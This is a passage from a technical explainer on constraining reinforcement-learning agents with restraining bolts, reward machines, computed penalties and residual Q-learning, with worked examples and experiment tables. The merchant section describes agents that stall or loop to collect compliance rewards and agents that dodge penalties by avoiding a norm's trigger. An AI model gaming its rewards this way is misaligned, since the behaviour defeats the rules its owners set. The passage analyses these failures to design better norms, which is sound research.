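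Researchers working on reward machines did state a suitable condition. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, study agents that receive only part of the state of their environment and use the machine's state as a memory. They define a *perfect* reward machine as one that satisfies

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | whole history) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

Here o is the agent's observation, r the reward, x the machine's state and a the action. In other words, once the agent knows its current observation and the machine's state, the rest of the past does not help predict what comes next. The paper proves that with a perfect machine, the best policy based on the observation and the machine's state is the best policy overall. The result also applies to a restraining bolt if o is the agent's own state, x the monitor state and r the summed reward.

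*Learning Reward Machines* extends a conference paper published in 2019, the same year as the restraining bolt. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the theorem to that conference paper and notes that whether a machine is perfect depends on the labelling function, which determines when each fluent is true. An owner who chooses fluents only to express the rule may therefore leave out something the agent needs.

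Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the difference with a world of three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green or the blue room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with a single state can assign the reward correctly, because this only requires detecting that the agent has eaten a cookie, but it doesn't help the agent remember which room it has already searched. A machine with four states, for "no cookie", "cookie in one of the two rooms", "cookie in green" and "cookie in blue", is perfect. Another machine with three states is not perfect but still lets the agent behave optimally, so a perfect machine is sufficient for optimal behavior but not necessary.

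A perfect machine exists whenever the agent has a finite number of possible beliefs about its environment. In the coin example, the agent has three possible beliefs before the lamp lights: the coin could be heads or tails, it must be heads, or it must be tails. Toro Icarte and colleagues also developed a way to learn such machines from recorded experience by searching for one that predicts which fluents can come next. In three partly hidden environments, agents that learned a machine this way clearly outperformed agents that used recurrent neural networks as their memory.

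Hidden fluents also limit a useful shortcut. Since the monitor's automaton is known, software can use one real step to calculate what the monitor would have sent from each of its other states. For the party with two guests, a single delivery would provide 17 training examples. But some of these may pair a monitor state with an event that could never happen in it. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that this biases what the agent learns when part of the environment is hidden.

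### The 2019 experiments

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the restraining bolt on two video games, an educational game, and the party. They used *n-step Sarsa*, a learning algorithm similar to Q-learning. Sarsa updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. The n-step version adds up the rewards from n steps, here 100, before it relies on an estimate. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for about 90% of its full value, which suits rules that take a long time to fulfil. The exploration rate was 0.2, so the agent tried a random action on about one step in five. The researchers report that the overall trend was not sensitive to these settings.

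An episode ended when the agent fulfilled the rule, could no longer fulfil any rule, or reached a maximum number of actions. The table includes the Minecraft runs, whose results appeared in the shorter 2020 paper.

| Task and rule | Agent's abilities | Run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks: clear the columns from left to right | Moves sideways and fires at bricks | 5 minutes | Learned the rule |
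| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks: same rule | Moves sideways to bounce the ball | 1 hour | Learned the rule |
| Sapientino: visit two cells of each of seven colours, in a set order | Moves in four directions | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits |
| Sapientino: visit all three cells of each colour, in a set order | Turns and drives | 1 hour | 21 correct visits |
| Cocktail party: one drink and one snack each for two guests, no alcohol for minors | Moves, grasps and delivers | 3 minutes | 4 correct deliveries |
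| Minecraft-like game: ten tasks of collecting resources and using tools | Moves in four directions | 5 minutes | Learned the ten tasks |
| Minecraft-like game: same ten tasks | Turns and drives | 15 minutes | Learned the ten tasks |

These experiments give good evidence that bolts and agents are interchangeable. In Breakout, two agents with different abilities each learned their own policy for following the same bolt. The Sapientino agents could also play the Minecraft-like game with the same kind of internal state, their position and orientation on a grid. Only their actions, their bolt and its fluents had to change.

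The party robot found a policy that followed the house rule after about one minute of simulation. The task was small, with two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack. The simulator was an abstract version of a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots.

All the reported learning took place in simulators. Moving the trained agent to the real world, with real sensors replacing virtual ones, assumes that the simulator reproduces everything relevant to the rule, including facts that only the bolt senses, such as the guests' ages.

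The bolt also helped the agents with a form of reward shaping, which the theorem does not include. Shaping gives part of the reward early, as the automaton gets closer to an accepting state. The paper omits the details for lack of space and reports no runs without shaping, so it is unclear how much the agents depended on it. It also reports no runs in which an agent received the extra reward but not the monitor state. Arguments like the one about the corridor are convincing without an experiment that the agent needs the monitor state, but such runs would have shown how much it matters in larger tasks.

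The run times are weak evidence of how long an owner should expect to wait. De Giacomo and colleagues chose a time limit for each problem that was long enough for the agent to find a policy that followed the rule, so the agents' success within the limit is partly a result of that choice. The researchers note that the policies were generally not optimal, so the experiments also do not test the theorem's claim about optimal policies.

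The most important missing result for someone who already has a trained agent is a comparison between adding the bolt to that agent and training a new one with the bolt from the start. De Giacomo and colleagues report no saving in training time from the earlier learning. Copying old Q-values might help when the rule changes only a few decisions, but it might slow learning when the agent has to give up a habit that earned it reward. Later work has not removed the training step. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, list the need to retrain whenever the norms change as a weakness of their earlier bolts.

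### Passing behaviour between different agents

A bolt describes behaviour through its own fluents, so it can also transfer a task between agents with different sensors and actions. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, using an expert that can perform a task but cannot describe the goal. The bolt's sensors record the expert's episodes as traces of fluents, and the expert labels each trace as good or bad. Software then builds an automaton from the traces, and the owner attaches it to the second agent as a new bolt.

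The automaton came from L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* normally relies on a teacher to say whether particular traces are good and whether its latest automaton is correct. Here the expert could answer neither question, so a program used the recordings to answer both. It returned "no" for any trace labelled bad and "yes" for every other trace. It accepted an automaton as correct once the automaton allowed all the good traces and none of the bad ones.

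Answering "yes" by default makes the learned rule lenient. If none of the bad recordings from a party includes a minor with a beer, the learned automaton could easily allow minors to have beer. De Giacomo and colleagues say that other defaults are possible and that the method needs enough good and bad traces to produce an accurate automaton.

They tried it on three pairs of agents, and in each pair the expert had the easier version of the task:

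- In Breakout, the expert fired bullets at the bricks and there was no ball. The learner had to use the ball and could not fire.
- In Sapientino, the expert moved up, down, left and right, while the learner had to turn and drive.
- In the Minecraft-like game, the expert could jump straight to any resource or tool, while the learner had to travel across the grid.

The project's web page, WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, shows how simple the recorded behaviour was. After the software removed the steps where no fluent was true, each task had only one good trace, which was "red, green, blue" in Sapientino and "iron, wood, factory" in the Minecraft-like game. The bad traces included an empty one and several with a missing or incorrect step.

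De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learner mastered the task in all three cases. They checked this by running its policy alongside the automaton for the original formula. This is a sounder test than judging the agent by the learned automaton it was trained on. They give no detailed results for the learners, saying only that the results were similar to those from 2019.

The researchers also labeled the expert's traces using a formula they already had, so the experiments did not test the method on an expert whose goal nobody had written down. That would be harder, because a person's labels could contain mistakes and L\* as used here cannot ignore them.

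The learner receives the expert's rule but none of its skill. The Breakout learner could not copy the expert's shots and had to find out for itself how to steer the ball into the right column. The two agents' actions don't have to match, but the learner must be able to bring about the same sequence of fluents. If the owner replaced the party robot with a model that had a different arm, the bolt could be learned from the old robot's good evenings, but the new robot would still have to practise with it in a simulator.

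## Choosing, ranking and updating rewards and penalties

The party robot's monitor now has a rule and can send the agent an extra reward, but the owner still has to decide how large that reward should be. The robot does not follow the rule if the reward is too small, and it may neglect its deliveries if the owner rewards the wrong thing. Some extra rewards cannot change the agent's goal, however large they are.

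### Rewards that only speed up learning

Engineers often add rewards as hints. A robot that earns 1 per delivery may wander for a long time before its first success, so they might also reward it for getting closer to a guest. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of hint that leaves the best policy unchanged. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds this reward at each step from state s to state s′:

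F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. For the robot, Φ could be higher the closer it is to a guest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that the hint is harmless. When the discounted hints from an episode of T steps are added up, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If an episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore doesn't change, and the robot gains nothing overall by walking back and forth in front of a guest.

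A penalty in this form has no lasting effect either. Suppose the owner sets Φ to 0 before the robot gives a minor a beer and to −5 afterwards, with γ = 0.9. The robot loses 4.5 when it hands over the beer. At every later step it receives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, and with discounting these rewards add up to the 4.5 it lost.

An extra goal is meant to change which policy is best, so its reward must not be potential-based. The owner can check this by comparing two complete episodes that start in the same state, one where the robot breaks the rule and one where it doesn't. If the discounted extra rewards add up to different totals, they are not potential-based and can change which policy is best.

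According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the 1999 result holds with an infinite horizon or an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. When episodes end, engineers usually set the potential to zero at the end. If an owner rewards progress through the automaton and forgets this step, the leftover potential can act as a reward for the final state and accidentally change the goal.

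Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent given potential-based hints makes the same updates as an agent without hints whose initial Q-values include the potential. These hints therefore only change where learning starts. Another method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, allows hints of any form but gradually reduces them to zero during training. That suits advice about how to find a guest, but it would be a mistake to use it for the alcohol rule, which would fade out too.

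### How large a penalty has to be

The potential-based form is also necessary in one sense. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other extra reward *may* change the best policy unless more is known about the environment. Whether it does in a particular case depends on its size. When there are two policies to compare, the penalty p for each violation must satisfy

p > (base value gained by breaking the rule) ÷ (discounted number of violations)

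The robot at the bar, three steps from the child and six from the adult, has a Q-value of 0.81 for delivering to the child and 0.59 for delivering to the adult. Going to the child therefore gains 0.22 but leads to one violation, whose penalty is multiplied by 0.81 because it is also three steps away. To change the robot's choice, the penalty must exceed 0.22 / 0.81, or about 0.27. A penalty of 0.2 would formally add a goal, but the robot would still take the beer to the child.

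Only the ratio between the penalty and the base reward matters, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. If the supplier had set a reward of 100 per delivery instead of 1, the threshold would be 27. This is why using the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues requires knowing roughly how large the base rewards are.

The owner should also check whether the agent's software alters rewards before learning from them. Some agents for Atari games clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which would make penalties of 5 and 500 identical. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation among the features of current systems that affect whether guarantees about reward shaping still hold.

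Delay also reduces a penalty's weight. With γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the decision that caused it has only 12% of its full weight.

### A merchant that stalls

The owner could reward the agent for following a rule instead of penalising it for breaking one. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) use a small example to show how this can fail.

A merchant is in a dangerous area, where bandits are attacking it. If it fights its way out, it passes a rock and then a tree on the way to a market. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The new rule forbids extracting wood from trees, and the merchant receives a reward r for every step at which the monitor finds it compliant. With discount factor γ, Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

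- **Obey:** fight, extract the ore, leave the tree alone and sell the ore. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Cut wood:** do the same but also extract and sell the wood. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall:** stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 attempts the merchant has taken the maximum damage and loses 50. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

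Obeying beats cutting wood only if r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 when γ = 0.9. Obeying beats stalling only if the additional rewards from the last five steps of stalling are worth less than the trip to the market. This requires r to be below 59.99, so no value of r meets both conditions.

The problem disappears if the monitor gives no reward for compliance and subtracts a penalty p for each violation. The obedient merchant then earns 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ = 75.4, whatever the penalty. Cutting wood is worth 143.0 − 0.6561p, since the violation happens four steps in and γ⁴ = 0.6561. The table shows the results of the formulas for two rewards and two penalties, with the best policy in each column in bold.

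| Policy | No rule | Reward of 50 per step | Reward of 110 per step | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.4 | 401.0 | 791.8 | 75.4 | **75.4** |
| Cut wood | **143.0** | **435.9** | 787.3 | **77.4** | 70.9 |
| Stall | −10.3 | 386.8 | **863.2** | −10.3 | −10.3 |

The threshold for the penalty is again 103.14, so 100 is slightly too low and 110 is enough. There is no longer an upper limit, because stalling earns the merchant nothing. With rewards, the merchant cuts wood when r is below about 73.6 and stalls when it is higher, so obeying is never the best of the three options.

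A lower discount factor would also help. With γ = 0.8, obeying is the best of the three policies for any r between 76.2 and 123.3. Neufeld and colleagues point out that lowering γ may not be an option if someone has already tuned it for the agent's main task, as the supplier of a finished robot probably has.

The published formula for cutting wood is questionable because it subtracts r only once, as if the monitor reset immediately after the violation. In the original restraining bolt, the automaton for "never extract wood" stays in a failed state after the first violation, so the merchant would lose r at every later step too. An r above 22.0 would then be enough to protect the tree.

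But the example leaves out some of the merchant's options, such as making one pointless escape attempt to collect an additional r and then carrying on to the market as before. This is worthwhile once r exceeds 21.6. So there is still no reward that makes the merchant both leave the tree alone and go straight to the market, though the gap between the two conditions is now 0.4 instead of 43. Neufeld and colleagues also observed this problem in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles to collect more rewards for compliance.

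Penalties also have a loophole, because an agent can escape them by avoiding the conditions that trigger a norm, for example by never serving minors.

### Three sets of norms with hand-picked penalties

Neufeld and colleagues call their penalty-based bolt, with its violation specifications and resets, a *normative restraining bolt*. They tested it on a larger map with several dangerous areas, trees and rocks. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight whenever bandits attacked.

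They trained it for 5,000 episodes on each of three sets of norms:

| Set | Norms | Extra reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacifist" | Avoid dangerous areas. If attacked in one, give up the goods. | −5 for entering, −120 for not giving up the goods | Gives up its goods in the dangerous area it cannot avoid, then avoids the next one |
| "Environmentally friendly" | Extract no wood, unless you have none. | −100 for extracting wood, +100 if the exception applies | Extracts wood exactly once |
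| "Early" | Reach the market before sunset. | −50 for being late | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The second pacifist norm is a contrary-to-duty norm, and the penalty for breaking it is 24 times the penalty for entering a dangerous area. A small penalty would not change the merchant's choice, because it loses everything it has collected if it gives up the goods, and the environment also punishes it for unloading anywhere except at the market. The size of a penalty mainly reflects how much the agent gains from a violation, not how important the norm is. An owner who sets penalties by how serious each violation seems could easily set some too low.

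If the reward for the exception in the environmentally friendly set were +120 instead of +100, the merchant would gain 20 for using its permission, on top of the value of the wood. At +80, it would still lose 20 for doing something the norms allow.

The results show that the bolt can produce the intended behaviour in all three cases. The paper shows one route on the map for each set. The researchers found the penalties by trial and error. On a map this small, a person can see whether the route is right and adjust a penalty if it isn't. This becomes harder with more norms, because each adjustment can make the agent break another norm.

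### Computing the penalties

In a 2025 paper that won an award at IJCAI, a large AI conference, Neufeld and colleagues calculate penalties instead of setting them by trial and error. The owner ranks the norms from most to least important, and the method finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. They call the result an *ordered normative restraining bolt*.

It relies on *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which an agent keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up at once. For N norms, the agent has N + 1 objectives. Objective i gives −1 whenever the agent violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and the last objective is the base reward. The agent learns a Q-value for each objective and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum

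Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N Q_N(s, a)

where Q is the Q-value for the base reward, Qᵢ the one for norm i, and the weight rᵢ is that norm's penalty. With fixed weights, this is equivalent to a normative restraining bolt. The new part is how the owner obtains the weights:

1. An algorithm called *convex hull value iteration* finds every policy that would be the best one for some choice of positive weights.
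2. From these, the software picks the policy with the fewest violations of the top norm. If several tie, it compares their violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking.
3. A *linear program*, a standard method for minimising a sum under constraints, finds the smallest total penalty at which the chosen policy beats each of the others by at least a small margin.
4. The agent learns by ordinary Q-learning with these penalties.

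On the small map with one tree, the third step can be done by hand. Obeying has a base value of 75.4 and no violations, and cutting wood has a base value of 143.0 and a discounted violation count of 0.6561. The program looks for the smallest r that satisfies

75.4 ≥ 143.0 − 0.6561r + margin

which again gives 103.14, plus a little for the margin. Larger problems have one such inequality for each competing policy.

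For the pacifist norms, the method found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 that the researchers had chosen by hand. Both sets of penalties led to the intended behaviour, and the hand-chosen ones were about 1.7 times larger than necessary. For the ban on wood, the method found a penalty of 88.1 instead of 100.

The method also handled a conflict between norms. The merchant was meant to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but every route crossed at least one. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable area but avoided the next one, even though the route through that one had more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, probably because the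 base reward already gives the merchant a motive to reach the market, so the penalty for being late only has to make up the difference.

### What the guarantees cover

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the ranking always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties respects the ranking. If the owner doesn't rank the norms, a policy that is best for all of them at once exists as long as every state has at least one action that is optimal for every norm. This condition fails when norms really conflict, which is why they need a ranking.

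"Fewest violations" here refers to the *discounted* count, in which later violations matter less. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations 10 and 11 steps from now count as 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66. The method would therefore rank the two later violations as better. That may suit a merchant, but probably not an owner who cares about the number of beers served to minors.

The proofs also assume that the agent's own state and action determine which fluents are true. This avoids the gap in the 2019 theorem, but it means the proofs don't apply to the party robot, which cannot sense anyone's age.

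The first step, value iteration, uses the environment's transition probabilities, so the owner needs a model of the environment to calculate the penalties. The agent can still learn by trial and error afterwards. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of candidate policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. For the conflict between two norms on the merchant's map, the calculation took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor, with up to 256 GB of memory.

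### Changing the norms later

Suppose the party moves to a house where minors may drink beer with their parents' permission, and the owner wants to switch off the ban for the evening. If the robot had a single combined Q-value, it would have to learn again, because that value includes the old penalty. An ordered bolt keeps a separate Q-value for each norm, so the owner can set the ban's weight to zero when the robot chooses its actions and restore it the next day. Successor features, which are used to train agents in advance for new goals, rely on a similar separation.

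Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the ban on wood and the exception for a merchant that has none. The exception took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, extracted wood from a later one once it was allowed to, and then obeyed the ban again.

According to the paper, suspending or restoring a norm may require solving the linear program again to get new weights for the remaining norms, but it does not require repeating convex hull value iteration. This applies to norms for which the agent has already learned Q-values in the same environment. A completely new norm needs its own automaton, which enlarges the state, and the agent must train to learn its Q-values. To keep the guarantee, the owner would also have to repeat the whole penalty calculation.

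Even a simple suspension may not lead to the best behaviour. A Q-value estimates the return from taking one action and then following a certain policy. In the paper's formula for suspending norms, that policy is the one the agent learned while all the norms were in force. If a tree stands beside the road, extracting the wood brings an immediate reward, so the merchant will do it as soon as the ban is lifted. If the tree is several steps off the road, the merchant has to rely on the stored values for the first step of the detour, which are based on a policy of leaving the tree alone. The detour therefore looks like a waste of time, and the merchant stays on the road until it has had more training.

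Ordered bolts support norm updates in a limited sense. The owner can switch known norms on and off without further learning, and the agent will respond sensibly when changing one decision is enough. If the new situation calls for a different plan, the agent needs further learning.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

The methods in both merchant papers store Q-values in a table, which is impractical for large environments. At a conference in Lisbon in July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues presented a version for neural networks, tested on Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze, eating food for points and avoiding two ghosts. For a short time after it eats a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The maze has two power pellets, and the highest possible score is 1,795.

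They used two common learning algorithms. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network, and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusts a policy directly while limiting the size of each change. The network receives 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, along with the state of each norm's automaton.

The researchers combined four norms in various ways:

- *Vegan*: eat no ghosts.
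- *Vegetarian*: eat no ghosts except the blue one.
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *Penalty*: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

Computing the penalties exactly was not feasible in this environment, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for them. For each combination, a program tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trained five policies with each set, had each policy play 1,000 games, and used the results to choose which penalties to try next. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so the 500 policies for one combination take about 2,500 core-hours.

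They then trained 20 new policies with the best penalties and had each play 10,000 games. The table shows average violations per game.

| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | vegan 3.64, hungry 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
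| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | hungry 0.41, vegan 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | hungry 0.04, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | hungry 0.12, vegan 0.86, penalty 0 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | hungry 0.03, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

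The vegan agents did very well. Their scores fell by more than 600 points, but the agents without norms had earned about 740 points per game from eating ghosts, so the ban on eating them accounts for roughly the whole loss. The PPO agent still ate a ghost about once every 200 games, which is acceptable in Pac-Man but perhaps not where a violation could hurt someone. An action mask can enforce a ban like this more strictly.

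When the hungry and vegan norms conflict, hungry takes priority, so the best an agent can do is eat one ghost early and none afterwards. PPO came close to this, while DQN usually lost the game. DQN may have done worse because it used penalties that the search had tuned with PPO. But it had also done worse on this combination in earlier tests with hand-picked penalties, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An owner who changes the learning algorithm may need to search for penalties again.

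Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game, and did fairly well on the vegetarian and hungry norms separately. Training failed on the remaining combinations. The researchers attribute this to the delay between when the agent decides not to eat a ghost and when it is penalized for that decision, at a score of 100. They suggest potential-based shaping. This would be a proper use of shaping, because the penalties already contain the goal and the agent only needs help finding it.

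They compared their results with the published figures for two other methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which both require an abstract model of the game. On the vegan norm, those methods had 0.19 and 0.06 violations per game, far more than the bolts. On the vegetarian norm, they had 0.05 and 0.03, about the same as the bolts. The bolts used more training steps, but each step was faster.

All these agents learned the game and the norms together. The experiments therefore do not show how quickly an agent already trained to play Pac-Man would adapt to a new norm, or whether penalties that work for an untrained agent also work for a trained one.

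### When a strict ranking goes wrong

The Pac-Man study also drops the strict ranking from the 2025 paper. Neufeld and colleagues explain why with the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip risks a collision, and under a strict ranking, no benefit from a lower norm or from the car's task can make up for even a tiny increase in that risk, so the car never leaves the garage. Likewise, a party robot with a strict ban on serving alcohol to minors and an imperfect age sensor might stop serving beer to anyone.

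Their search uses a softer ranking. It gives each policy the total

(score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ b^w(i) × complianceᵢ

where complianceᵢ is 1 if the agent never breaks norm i and falls towards 0 as violations increase. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The researchers chose b = 10, so with two ranked norms, full compliance counts for 100 on the more important one and 10 on the other, while a perfect score counts for 1. A very large b restores the strict ranking.

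When the hungry and vegetarian norms were combined, raising b only slightly improved compliance with hungry, the more important norm, and made compliance with vegetarian much worse. The owner still has to choose b, but can do so using violation rates, which are easier to judge than raw penalties.

Another option is to set limits instead of exchange rates between norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, an older multi-objective method. The agent treats all actions as equally good for the top norm if their Q-values for that norm reach a threshold, then uses the next objective to choose among them. An owner could set the threshold so that the car may accept the ordinary risk of a short drive but not the risk of driving through a snowstorm.

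Under both approaches, the agent still obeys a norm unless another norm or its task outweighs it. Tulcan's TU Wien thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), argues that a set of norms may not cover every situation in which breaking one is justified. His *value-based* ordered bolt treats norms as products of human values and permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it. A rule that keeps the party robot out of the kitchen, for example, might exist to protect the guests. If a guest collapsed in there, the same concern for safety would be a reason to let the robot in with a glass of water.

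## Changing what a frozen policy does

An add-on has to change a frozen policy's behaviour from the outside. An action mask can do this only by blocking actions. If the owner can read the policy's action probabilities, an add-on can instead multiply each one by a factor that reflects how much extra reward the action should bring. Finding that factor requires training or planning. The owner doesn't need to know the base reward, as long as the policy's probabilities reflect how valuable its actions are.

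### What action probabilities reveal

An ordinary Q-learning agent ends up choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Its behaviour shows which action ranked highest, but not by how much. A *maximum-entropy policy* reveals more. During training, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of the reward. The best policy for this combined objective gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value:

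π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Z(s)

The *temperature* α sets the size of the bonus. Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a) / α) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q is a "soft" Q-value, which includes future bonuses for randomness as well as future rewards.

Suppose the party robot is beside a guest and hands over a beer with probability 0.8 or a juice with probability 0.2. If α is 1, the Q-value for beer is higher than the one for juice by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. If α is 0.1, the difference is about 0.139. The two Q-values are still unknown, because adding 10 to both would give the same probabilities.

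### Deriving residual Q-learning

*Residual Q-Learning* (2023) used this relationship to add a goal to a policy without knowing its base reward. Li, Tang and colleagues wanted to adapt policies that imitate human behaviour, such as driving, where nobody has written down a reward. The derivation is easiest to follow when both temperatures and the weight of the base reward are 1.

Taking logarithms of the formula for π gives

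Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + log Z(s)

The soft Q-value also satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, where r is the base reward and E is the average over possible next states s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ log Z(s′) ]

The owner wants a policy that is optimal for r + x, where x is the extra reward. Its Q-value satisfies

Q_new(s, a) = r(s, a) + x(s, a) + γ E[ log Σ exp Q_new(s′, a′) ]

with the sum over the actions a′ available in s′. The add-on learns only the difference between the two, D = Q_new − Q, which Li and colleagues call the *residual* Q-function.

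1. Subtract the equation for Q from the equation for Q_new. The base reward r appears in both, so it cancels:

   D(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ E[ log Σ exp Q_new(s′, a′) − log Z(s′) ]

2. Replace Q_new(s′, a′) with D(s′, a′) + Q(s′, a′), and then write Q in terms of the base policy:

   Q_new(s′, a′) = D(s′, a′) + log π(a′|s′) + log Z(s′)

3. The term log Z(s′) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the sum:

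   log Σ exp Q_new(s′, a′) = log Z(s′) + log Σ π(a′|s′) exp D(s′, a′)

4. Put this back into the equation from step 1. The two log Z(s′) terms cancel:

   D(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ E[ log Σ π(a′|s′) exp D(s′, a′) ]

Everything on the right is available to the add-on: the extra reward, the base policy's probabilities and its own current estimate of D. It can therefore learn D from experience much as Q-learning learns Q. The new policy is

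π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp D(s, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Researchers also use this formula to steer language models as they generate text.

In the general version, the base reward has a weight w, the base policy a temperature α and the new policy a temperature β:

π_new(a|s) ∝ exp( (D(s, a) + wα log π(a|s)) / β )

The owner of a finished robot probably doesn't know α. But w and α appear only as a product, so Li and colleagues tune wα as a single number. A larger value keeps the robot closer to its old behaviour. The drawback is that the owner can't calculate in advance how large a penalty must be in units of the base reward.

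The base policy's parameters never change, but D is usually a neural network that needs training. If the rule depends on history, D can take the monitor state as input while the base policy receives only its usual state.

### How far an extra reward can shift the policy

When the episode ends after the next action, D is the extra reward. Suppose the owner gives the robot an extra reward of ln 8, about 2.08, for handing over juice instead of beer. This multiplies the juice's probability of 0.2 by 8, giving 1.6, and leaves the beer's at 0.8. Dividing both by their total of 2.4 gives probabilities of two thirds for juice and one third for beer.

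Rare actions need much larger rewards. If the base probability of juice were 0.001, juice would need an extra reward of ln(0.999 / 0.001), about 6.9, to become as likely as beer. At a probability of one in a million it would need 13.8, and at zero no finite reward would be enough.

Penalties have a similar limit. At the bar, the robot has a 70% probability of carrying the beer to the child. If D is −5 for that action and 0 for the others, the probability falls to about 1.5% but not to zero, so a strict ban still requires an action mask.

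The advantage of learning D appears when an action matters for what it leads to. Suppose the robot is equally likely to go to the garden or the hall. The owner offers an extra reward of 3 for serving a snack in the garden and 2 for serving one in the hall. Once there, the base policy serves a snack with probability 0.001 in the garden, perhaps because rain ruins the food, and 0.5 in the hall. Without discounting, the residual values are

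- garden: ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e³) ≈ 0.02
- hall: ln(0.5 + 0.5 × e²) ≈ 1.43

The new policy goes to the hall about 80% of the time. An add-on that ignored the base policy when estimating future extra reward would favour the garden, where the reward is larger.

### Tests of residual Q-learning

Li and colleagues added a goal to trained policies in four simulated tasks. They compared the resulting policies with ones trained on both rewards from the start.

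| Task and added goal | Measure | Base policy | With added goal | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart: stay near the centre | Average distance from the centre | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Drive a car up a mountain: avoid negative actions | Negative actions per episode | 42.3 | 37.9 | 27.9 |
| Drive on a highway: keep right | Average lane, from 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
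| Park a car: don't touch the lines | Episodes without touching a line | 57.6% | 96.1% | 74.2% |

The policies still performed well on their original tasks. On the highway, the success rate stayed at 97% and the average base reward fell from 44.7 to 42.2. In the parking task, the success rate went from 99.1% to 98.7%. The adapted parking policy touched the lines less often than the one trained on both rewards, but earned slightly less base reward. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to approximation errors in the networks, so it is not evidence that adding a goal later works better than including it from the start.

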